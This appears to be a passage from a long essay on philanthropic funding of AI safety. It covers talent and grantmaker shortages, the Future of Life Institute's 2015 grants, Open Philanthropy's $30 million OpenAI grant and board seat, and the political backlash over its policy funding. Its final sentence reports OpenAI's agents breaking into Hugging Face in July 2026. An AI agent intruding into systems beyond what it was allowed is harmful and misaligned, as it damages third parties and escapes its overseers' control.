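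The claims do not depend on one another. A foundation could have plenty of staff and still find few projects ready to fund, or it could have many excellent applicants and nobody free to read their proposals. Only the claim about technical people is about the field itself. In the 2015 report, staff had already noted that very little work on the risks came from researchers with substantial expertise in machine learning. They asked, but did not answer, whether a philanthropist could help by paying for PhD, postdoctoral or fellowship programmes.

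### What one more person or one more dollar would add

The forum post *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire several talented people who have asked to join. A donation would help the second organisation a lot but make little difference to the first.

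One measure of an organisation's talent constraint is how large a donation it would give up to keep its latest good hire. A group that could replace the person within weeks would give up very little. One that expected to search for a year might give up $1 million, even if the salary were only $100,000.

Money can bring more people into a field, since higher salaries attract applicants and scholarships pay for training. A talent constraint therefore usually means that adding suitable people takes a long time, or that each one costs much more than the last.

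A shortage of staff time or mentors can also hold a field back. In an invented example, a funder has $6 million to train safety researchers. Each mentor can supervise a group of four trainees, and each group costs $400,000 a year. The money would cover 15 groups and ten people are able to mentor, but the funder's only grantmaker can investigate five groups a year. The funder therefore supports 20 trainees and leaves $4 million unspent.

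| Change | Groups the money covers | Mentors | Groups the staff can investigate | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Twice the money | 30 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Twice the mentors | 15 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| One more grantmaker | 15 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Three more grantmakers | 15 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Three more grantmakers and twice the mentors | 15 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

At the start the funder is short of grantmakers, so doubling the money or the mentors achieves nothing. With three more grantmakers, the mentors run out, and with twice as many mentors as well, the money does. Whether the funder is short of talent or money therefore depends on the year. Real limits are less rigid, because a funder can pay a professor to teach less and some trainees become mentors within a few years.

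### The plan for fellowships and training

In 2017 Dewey described much the same difficulty as a puzzle with many "chickens and eggs". A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where the two can meet and agree on what matters, and none of these is much use without the others.

Open Philanthropy had been supporting students mainly through their professors, but it hoped to offer a fellowship for PhD students in machine learning that autumn. Karnofsky had proposed this kind of "pipeline building" a year earlier. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from these students, because they would start thinking about the problems early and explore a wide range of approaches. He also wanted to support workshops at academic conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning. He warned that the fellowship would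 be experimental, since Open Philanthropy had never run one.

Training did not remove the need for staff time. Dewey said the project's interests were a little unusual and hard to communicate, so he spent a lot of time talking with professors and students before making grants. A machine learning fellowship also helped little with strategy and policy.

### Who could have used more money

People may not have been the only shortage. After several months of conversations, Karnofsky himself believed that some of the organisations focused on the risks had "substantial room for more funding", meaning that they could put a lot more money to good use. He did not name them or give an amount. Evan Gaensbauer, writing at the time, estimated the field's room for more funding at $10–25 million for 2016. Even the low end is more than Farquhar later found the whole field had spent that year.

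The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme is better evidence, because researchers could say what they wanted. The institute organised a conference in Puerto Rico that January, and Musk announced his gift soon afterwards. The institute then invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million in grants. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety.

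The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* set no upper limit on requests, but gave $100,000 to $500,000 as the expected range for a typical project. In *AI grant results*, Max Tegmark (2015), the physicist who led the institute, called the response overwhelming. About 300 applicants requested a total of about $100 million. The average request, about $330,000, was within the expected range, so the total does not seem to come from a few very large requests. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals.

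Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to contribute. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, who also sat on the review panel. They concluded that the institute would have to reject several promising proposals because Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel's final meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

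Open Philanthropy's contribution could also fill gaps left by Musk's $6 million, which the institute had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. If the institute chose a one-year project, it could not move money from the later years to pay for another. Lempel helped rework the budgets of some shorter projects so that they ran for longer.

On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the programme awarded roughly 7% of the total requested.

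### How much of the $100 million was worth funding

Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, so the gap between $100 million and $7 million doesn't prove that a lack of money was the problem. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, only about 20% on top of what Musk had allowed for the round, and chose to stop there. GiveWell reported that the institute had polled its reviewers and estimated how many first-stage proposals were high-quality. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the applications were strong overall, but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate had implied.

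The unmet need therefore depends on which applications deserved money. If all of them did, it was about $93 million. If only the invited quarter did, and they asked for the average amount, they wanted about $25 million, of which $18 million went unmet. By the panel's standard for the strongest proposals, Open Philanthropy's contribution met the whole need. The $100 million requested is evidence against a simple shortage of people, but it is much weaker evidence of how many applicants would have done the work well.

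The programme's small budgets probably worsened the shortage of very strong proposals. After the first stage, the institute told finalists that they were more likely to succeed if they asked for less than $100,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy's staff that they were considering withdrawing because the proposals were long and the sums modest. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Staff did not learn why, but they suspected that the small budgets contributed, and that this might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. If they were right, part of the apparent talent shortage came from offering too little money.

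Disinterested judges are also hard to find in a small field. One applicant was a friend of several Open Philanthropy staff and a paid adviser to the project. Five applicants had worked at or held associate positions with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead was still an associate. Given these ties, an outside panel was a sensible precaution. GiveWell disclosed the ties and thought the panel had judged proposals consistently on quality.

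### What Open Philanthropy thought two years later

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the projects a year and a half after they began. Dewey thought four of the 37 were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they probably would not have happened without the programme. He had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements.

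He was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would quite possibly have done similar work without them. Staff had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. That risk grows when a funder offers money faster than people become interested in the subject.

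Open Philanthropy's contribution probably allowed about eight projects to be funded that had been below the cut-off when it decided to give. Six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei's advice may have mattered as much. He had argued for 11 proposals in the first stage, of which ten advanced and four eventually won grants. Staff thought those four would probably not have won grants without him. His advice cost very little compared with the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy gave, so the episode is good evidence that a well-informed judge can be very valuable to a funder.

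By then the programme had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy claimed only a small share of the credit, since the programme would have gone ahead without it. Many of the projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, less than staff expected one graduate student to cost. This surprised the staff, who planned to find out how the researchers managed. Grants of this size could help people already in universities spend some time on safety, but could hardly pay for many new researchers.

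Lempel believed that the results had been worth the money, but he was less confident that they had been worth the substantial time he had spent on the programme. This supports Karnofsky's claim that staff time was scarcer than money, at least for Open Philanthropy. It also shows that an expert panel saves less time than one might hope. Lempel still had to follow the proposals, advise the institute and help with budgets.

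### 80,000 Hours and the word "talent"

Others besides Open Philanthropy also thought that people were scarcer than money. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued that the causes effective altruists considered most pressing were already more constrained by talent than by funding. It expected the balance to shift further towards talent over the next two to five years. It recommended less "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and more direct work on important problems.

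The forecast seemed to come true in a 2019 survey, where effective altruist organisations rated talent 3 out of 5 as a constraint and funding 1 out of 5. But those organisations worked on many causes, and a survey of existing organisations leaves out people who never found the money to start one.

By then 80,000 Hours had become unhappy with its slogan. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, it accepted part of the blame for the confusion and explained that a problem area usually lacks particular skills rather than talent in general. Benjamin Todd, who had written the 2015 article, added a note in April 2019 recommending that readers think about specific skills instead.

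Todd's favourite example was AI safety. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, he said that many groups in the field, including DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits, had plenty of money but lacked certain kinds of people. This is close to Karnofsky's claim about technical backgrounds, and it is more useful than saying the field lacked "talent" because it suggests whom to train. A generally able graduate who heard in 2015 that the field needed talent could easily have concluded that it needed her, and then found that these groups wanted people with years of experience in machine learning.

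### The 2025 call for more donors

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy asked other donors to give more. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) offers four reasons why outside money was still valuable, although the organisation had been funding the cause for ten years:

- Good Ventures, its main source of money, declined some excellent opportunities. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, might not suit it.
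- Many organisations needed money from several sources, especially in policy, where a group's funders affect how others see it. A group working on European policy benefits from European donors.
- Good Ventures and its advisers supplied so much of the money that other donors could correct their mistakes. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to expand its support for technical safety research.
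- The field as a whole still received too little money for the size of the risks.

For these reasons, staff believed they could usually recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures gave to AI safety. This figure needs some caution, because they published no calculation and the organisation was looking for donors to advise. Open Philanthropy also estimated that work on climate change had received about 20 times as much philanthropic funding as AI safety. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, well above the tallies for that year, so Open Philanthropy probably counted more kinds of work.

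If organisations need several sources of funding, a field can be short of money while its largest donor has money to spare. Suppose an organisation could use $4 million a year but wants no more than half of its budget to come from Good Ventures. If other donors give $1 million, Good Ventures can add only $1 million, leaving the organisation with $2 million. Another $1 million from other donors would let Good Ventures add $1 million too, but increasing Good Ventures' own funds would not help the organisation. Open Philanthropy described this kind of implicit matching.

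The essay also reports progress on the shortage of technical people. MATS, a research training programme that Open Philanthropy supported, reported that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact had trained more than 4,500 people through online courses. AI progress had greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. The obstacle for newcomers was often finding a mentor and a first research opportunity.

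### Too few people to give the money away

Open Philanthropy was still short of staff after its small early years. Peter Favaloro, who set up a new team there for technical safety grants, wrote in a forum comment that a lack of grantmakers had held this work back too much for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added that staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and were somewhat surprised by how few excellent, shovel-ready grants they found. Both points are similar to Karnofsky's views in 2016.

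By May 2026 the shortage was delaying more money. A grantmaker at the renamed Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through donations and investments. Most of that money was held up because only a tiny number of advisers could find and check opportunities. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, those millions would usually sit in an account for another year.

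The post was a job advertisement, and one commenter was sceptical. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two and directs millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements. He asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same if that method worked.

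A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that good organisations could still lack money for several reasons. Some wanted to diversify their funders, and some had found new uses for money too recently for staff to have reassessed them. Others were waiting for an investigation that nobody had time to do. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. He also said that most new staff time on his team would go into planning strategy and finding founders for projects that did not exist yet, work that takes far longer than answering applications.

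The reply is convincing about new projects, but it concedes part of the critic's point. An organisation below the funder's standard would not get a grant however many grantmakers there were. A funder that insists on careful investigation will also run out of staff time sooner. Coefficient Giving seems to have accepted some of this, since it later shortened its investigations. It reported that a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and that it had approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It still named staff time as the main thing preventing it from doing more.

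In the same discussion, the grantmaker explained why hiring was slow. He said that generalist roles often suited people straight out of university, but that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. It was therefore short of mentors too. Another commenter pointed out that the successful young hires the grantmaker had mentioned had all gone to Harvard or Oxford, which suggests that a wider search might have found more.

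### Moved or misdescribed?

The shortage shifted partly from money to people. In 2015, researchers with good ideas lacked even modest sums, and the clearest evidence is the roughly eight projects that Open Philanthropy's grant rescued. Later, the big donors had more money than they could easily place. The kind of people in short supply has also changed, as training programmes now supply many beginners while the field looks for mentors, managers and founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving said that it and other funders did not receive promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to see. Leaders who answered a recent survey of the field also ranked talent as a bigger constraint than funding, though people who already run funded organisations are the least likely to have been stopped by a lack of money.

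"Talent" was the wrong word for the shortage from the beginning, because it covered several kinds of people whom a funder has to find or train in different ways. It also left out the funder's own limits. Karnofsky was more precise in May 2016, and his claim about staff time has held up. Ten years later Coefficient Giving was finding and funding far more grants than in 2016, but it was still short of people to do it.

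## How the funding could do harm

A badly chosen grant can be worse than leaving the money unspent. Karnofsky warned in May 2016 that in this field it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good," and he described several ways this could happen, each starting with a step that looks helpful.

### The harms Karnofsky expected

Karnofsky worried most about publicity. If a group raised the profile of AI risk, journalists could turn a careful argument into a story about killer robots, and frightened officials could write rules before anyone knew what the rules should do. He believed publicity had already produced some inaccurate coverage. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, because the systems of the time posed few risks and did a lot of good. Rules might slow the development of those systems, or drive research underground or abroad.

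Crude coverage can do damage even if no regulation follows. In the 2015 report, staff agreed with Stuart Russell that many critics were rebutting stories about conscious machines with hostile emotions, not the risks that Russell and Bostrom feared. Dustin Moskovitz still worried about this confusion years later. He wrote in a forum comment that work on "digital minds" (the possibility that AI systems have minds of their own) encourages people to think that AI safety is about consciousness and "Terminator scenarios".

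Talk of risk could also turn AI researchers who oppose regulation against anyone whose warnings seem likely to bring it about. Karnofsky noted that a group could provoke this reaction merely by appearing to raise the alarm. That would defeat his plan, since he wanted top researchers to take the lead on the risks.

Some hostility did come, including from supporters of regulation. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), two computer scientists criticised Open Philanthropy's emphasis on catastrophe because they wanted more regulation of existing AI. Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared that it would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science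 fiction". Karnofsky had prepared for researchers to object that talk of risk would lead to too much regulation, but not that it would lead to the wrong kind.

Another danger was funding research that leading researchers had not helped to choose. If a foundation pays for work that experts consider confused, they may dismiss the whole subject, and students may learn that working on it is bad for their careers. Better projects would then struggle too. Muehlhauser later suspected that early advocates of nanotechnology had hurt their field in a similar way, by alienating scientists in neighbouring fields. Karnofsky wrote that good advice was hard to get because leading researchers are extremely busy.

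Finally, people whose salaries depend on discussing misuse have a reason to draw as much attention to it as possible, and that attention makes premature regulation more likely. They have this incentive even if they are sincere, because a group can raise money more easily when its subject is in the news. Karnofsky thought exaggerated fears had already made premature regulation a real possibility, so staying out of the debate would not remove the danger. That was one reason he wanted to fund independent advice on regulation.

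This aim is fair but hard to carry out, because a think tank that finds nothing to regulate gives its donor little reason to renew the grant. A funder can reduce the problem by promising money for many years whatever the analysts conclude. Karnofsky favoured similarly steady support for other reasons.

### Why the staff expected better regulation

In the 2015 report, staff wrote that the risks and the policy options were poorly understood, and that calling for regulation would be premature. They accepted that funding the field might lead to unwarranted regulation, but guessed that the funding was more likely to prevent such regulation than to cause it.

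They expected that more thoughtful attention to policy would make regulation likely only if it were needed. This assumes that the analysts are as willing to reject a rule as to propose one. A donor who enters the field out of fear of catastrophe will tend to meet and trust people who share that fear, so the funding could lead to more proposed rules even if every analyst worked in good faith.

They also pointed out that governments might regulate AI whatever funders did, in which case extra attention could make the rules better. This was the soundest of the three reasons, because governments did not need philanthropists to prompt their interest in regulating AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and interest in Congress grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT.

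Their last reason was that technical research was particularly unlikely to increase regulation, because officials would see less need to step in if computer scientists seemed to be paying attention to the risks. Staff conceded that such research might instead draw attention to safety problems, and by 2023 that effect looked stronger. In May of that year, researchers and executives signed a public warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier. That September, Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, and from others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

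### Safeguards and the echo chamber

Karnofsky's main protection against these harms was knowing the people involved, both leading AI researchers and those most worried about long-term risks. Dewey had ties to both groups. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, had been a research associate at MIRI, and knew some machine learning researchers through the 2015 grants programme.

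Karnofsky also set out working principles for staff, who should keep AI's benefits in view when they discussed its risks, rely on technical experts for technical judgements, and take a lot of advice before committing to major grants. They should prefer work useful in many possible futures to work that depended on a precise prediction.

Expert advice is a good way to avoid funding research that experts would find foolish. It helps less with press coverage, which no funder controls, and almost not at all with the incentives of people paid to discuss misuse. Close ties to leading researchers could also do harm, because many of them work for the companies building the technology, and a funder may come to see its risks as they do.

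The project's talks with outside researchers were its main check on its own thinking. Only "a couple" of the 25 people who talked to staff, or about 8%, were highly sceptical. But staff had requested 35 conversations, and ten did not take place, in some cases because likely sceptics declined. If all ten of the missing people were highly sceptical, the true share was 12 out of 35, or about 34%. Karnofsky was surprised to meet so few sceptics, but the conversations are weak evidence of how many there were.

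The talks also could do little about his worry that he was in an "echo chamber". His advisers had discussed the subject with him at length, while most of the outsiders had hardly thought about it and often had little time. The outsiders were generally supportive, but people who have not examined an argument cannot confirm it. The conversations were confidential, so readers could not see the sceptics' best points or judge how well staff had answered them. In the earlier investigation, GiveWell had published notes from its conversations with three senior computer scientists.

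Karnofsky's history as a sceptic counts somewhat in his favour, since he did not start out agreeing with his friends. But he changed his mind over the years as he grew closer to them, as one would expect whether they were teaching him something or merely persuading him. A much better test would have been to pay a well-informed sceptic to spend several months on the case against the plan, and to publish the result.

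### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy staff responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), intensive study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

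OpenAI could spend the money on anything, but Open Philanthropy wanted influence. Although staff thought general support would probably do some good in itself, they wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. They were looking for organisations outside academia and government that explicitly aimed to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit. Such organisations could employ safety researchers, make safety research respectable, and shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close.

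Staff expected the size of the OpenAI grant to surprise readers. They argued that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on safety. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would leave them better placed to react to whatever happened.

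They had at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, which Dewey also declined to endorse in his 2017 talk. But OpenAI had since published material closer to their view, and they no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these personal ties. It did not mention that in 2016 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, a business link that Politico later reported.

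Disclosing a bias lets readers allow for it but does not remove it. Staff wrote that their choice of OpenAI and DeepMind relied largely on the views of their technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. They also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding. Even so, this was the kind of situation Karnofsky had feared when he wrote about an echo chamber, and a $30 million grant depended on it. Staying close to leading researchers made the field less likely to seem amateurish, but it also led a funder of AI safety to help pay for more powerful AI.

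### Did the money speed up AI?

Soon after the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI could do harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, competition from OpenAI would make DeepMind more likely to rush, and openly published results would help less careful groups catch up. If it did not, which he thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, recruits and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on AI risk. He counted Karnofsky's time among the losses.

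Several commenters disagreed. One said it made no sense to describe a race between two laboratories, because Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu also had strong research groups. Andrew Schreiber thought a race was coming but that DeepMind had done far more to start it, when its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and caught the attention of governments across Asia. Another argued that people would take safety more seriously if an organisation with impressive AI of its own was working on it. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind, but said Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake.

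These replies are mostly about whether OpenAI's existence was harmful, but the effect of the grant depends on how much difference $30 million made. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that the sum was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have, so OpenAI must instead have wanted the endorsement of the main donor to AI safety. Someone new to the subject might see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and its critics, hear no public objections, and conclude that everyone approved.

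A commenter replied that donors had only pledged the $1 billion, and that OpenAI might have much less in the bank. This turned out to be right: OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the total. Hoffman also answered this point, arguing that if the money mattered, the grant had enlarged an organisation that he thought increased the danger.

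Moskovitz later defended the grant in comments under his own name. He thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. With less money, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019, or its other funders would have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed things down. He was well informed, having reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, but the two of them also had the most reason to judge the grant favorably.

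His account is plausible, but money that let OpenAI put off seeking investors also paid for research. OpenAI trained its first GPT language models during the three years of the grant. Nobody can measure how much later they would have appeared without it, and other laboratories were working on similar systems.

OpenAI's importance doesn't settle whether the grant would do good or harm either. Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of being among the first to build transformative AI and that, if it was, Karnofsky's influence would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while the faster progress would raise it by half a point. The grant would then lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. If the sizes of the two effects were swapped, it would raise the chance by 0.1 points. Doubling the 20% to 40% would double the benefit in the first case and the harm in the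 second. The claim that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important was correct, but it was as much a reason to be careful about the grant as a reason to make it.

### What happened to the board seat

Open Philanthropy planned to review each year, and more closely at the end of the three years, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI. The public has learned little about whether it did. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal limits might prevent him from saying more and that any one director's influence is hard to demonstrate.

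Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

Critics returned to the grant after this outcome. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, Fowler argued that it had been obviously bad from the beginning. Private companies rarely turn down huge profits, he wrote, so OpenAI was always likely to put progress ahead of safety. He added that the board could not remove Altman, and that the partnership had helped OpenAI present itself as safe and had probably led people to take jobs there. He wanted those responsible for the grant kept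 away from decisions about AI safety.

Others replied that he was judging by hindsight. One pointed out that Altman might well have stayed out, and critics would then hardly call the effect on governance underwhelming. Another thought the grant had looked like a good decision in 2017 but had probably done more harm than good, though he was very unsure. A third saw nothing wrong with buying the seat and thought the mistake was failing to keep it.

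Wei Dai, another commenter, objected to how Karnofsky responded in 2022 when someone raised the agreements that stopped former OpenAI employees from criticising the company. Karnofsky said he did not know whether OpenAI used them. Dai thought he could have asked people inside the company, or offered to hear from employees in confidence. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but his years inside the company made him well placed to ask.

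Fowler's argument from profit is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017 and Karnofsky's board seat was one way of trying to keep it on course. But Open Philanthropy had paid $30 million for that seat and filled it with Karnofsky, who had a family tie to one of OpenAI's researchers. When that researcher left to compete with OpenAI, Karnofsky had to leave as well. Staff knew about the tie in 2017 and could have chosen a director without one, or asked for a lasting right to name a successor, but the published description of the grant includes no such right.

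The nonprofit has survived as the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring of OpenAI that left the foundation with 26% of the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy valued the foundation at roughly $130 billion, much of it on paper. Some of that money may eventually pay for safety research, though the foundation's wealth now depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

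### Depending on one donor

When Open Philanthropy explained the OpenAI grant in 2017, it wrote that it often hesitated to supply too large a share of an organisation's money. It was comfortable with its share at OpenAI but less so with its share at other groups working on AI risk. Karnofsky had not included this danger in his 2016 list.

If one donor provides most of a field's funding, a change in that donor's circumstances can affect the whole field at once. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Groups in those areas had to look for new donors, and others could see that the same might happen to them. An organisation that depends on one donor may avoid any project or opinion that could embarrass that donor, without being asked to. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast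 in which Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that Open Philanthropy had been stifled by its main funder's concern for public relations.

A funder who cares about its reputation may also avoid careless publicity, which was one of Karnofsky's aims. But one donor's caution or mistake then affects everybody. Moskovitz said he wanted a more diverse group of funders for this reason, so that others would share the damage to reputation as well as the expense.

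### Fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy became much more active in policy after 2016. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for fellows to work on technology in government, and the programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had written the 2019 article on structural risk with Allan Dafoe. By October 2023, according to Politico, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading work on AI legislation. Others worked in federal departments and think tanks.

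The think tanks received larger sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million for research on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded the Georgetown centre, and in September 2023 he became a trustee of a body that helps govern Anthropic.

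Critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy's funding gave a small network too much influence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had an interest. Some people funded by Open Philanthropy supported requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. Raji and Venkatasubramanian objected that this would protect companies that could afford to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, although he promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

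Open Philanthropy replied that licences would burden the richest companies most and leave smaller ones free. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the suggestion that money motivated its staff or grantees was misguided. Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not select fellows for their views on AI risk. A 2022 document said the programme welcomed candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but also valued ideological diversity.

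Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert, which is only partly fair, since Politico took many of the fellows' names and placements from Horizon's own website. But a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent a detailed licensing proposal to several people in April 2023 and asked them to keep it off the internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND said the document was not final and that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

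Karnofsky thought policy funding would backfire because people paid to discuss the risks would seek attention. Instead, much of the work in Washington was quiet, which made it look suspicious. Publishing proposals and prominently disclosing who paid the fellows would not have satisfied every critic, but it would have removed the easiest complaint. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure.

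### The political reaction

Criticism came from several political directions. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter from December 2023, reported that some RAND employees feared the organization had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis 2023) described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, that had appeared within a few months. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, covered much the same network.

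The sharpest response concerned President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which, among other things, required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of very large models. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny asking for details of RAND's part in the order (Cruz 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, especially for the section on safety. RAND's spokesperson had said it gave only initial recommendations for some provisions.

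Cruz treated the order as part of a plan to censor and spy on Americans, and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. That label was wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, but a reader who knew about the OpenAI grant, the board seats and the investment in Anthropic could easily have made the same mistake. The links meant to give Open Philanthropy influence over the companies made it look like their agent.

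Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That December he signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. Resentment of Open Philanthropy's network may have contributed, but companies had stronger reasons to want the change. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, notes that shortly before the December order, OpenAI had argued for overriding state rules.

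Funding policy work associated AI safety with one party's programme for a time, a harm that Karnofsky did not discuss in 2016. The association was not permanent, and by November 2026 Trump himself was talking about building safeguards with China.

### Were the new laws premature?

The 2015 report and the May 2016 posts did not define premature regulation. Their reasons suggest the term meant rules that governments adopted before anyone understood the risks and the remedies, and that slowed useful AI or pushed research elsewhere without preventing much harm.

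The licensing proposals of 2023 came closest, but Congress did not pass them. AI systems had then shown little ability to cause a catastrophe, and officials had no reliable test for refusing a licence. In California, a political group linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, campaigned against it, much as Karnofsky had feared, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

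The laws that did take effect are more modest. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and has protected employees who raise concerns. Since August 2025, European rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Neither set of rules requires a company to get a licence before training a model.

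A reporting rule is harder to call premature than a licensing rule, because it is meant to help governments learn about a risk they do not yet understand. Biden's order was early, since probably no model in use in 2023 was large enough to meet its main threshold, but reporting would have been a small burden on companies and might have given officials some practice. The later laws came when AI systems could already do serious damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a requirement to report such incidents looked overdue.

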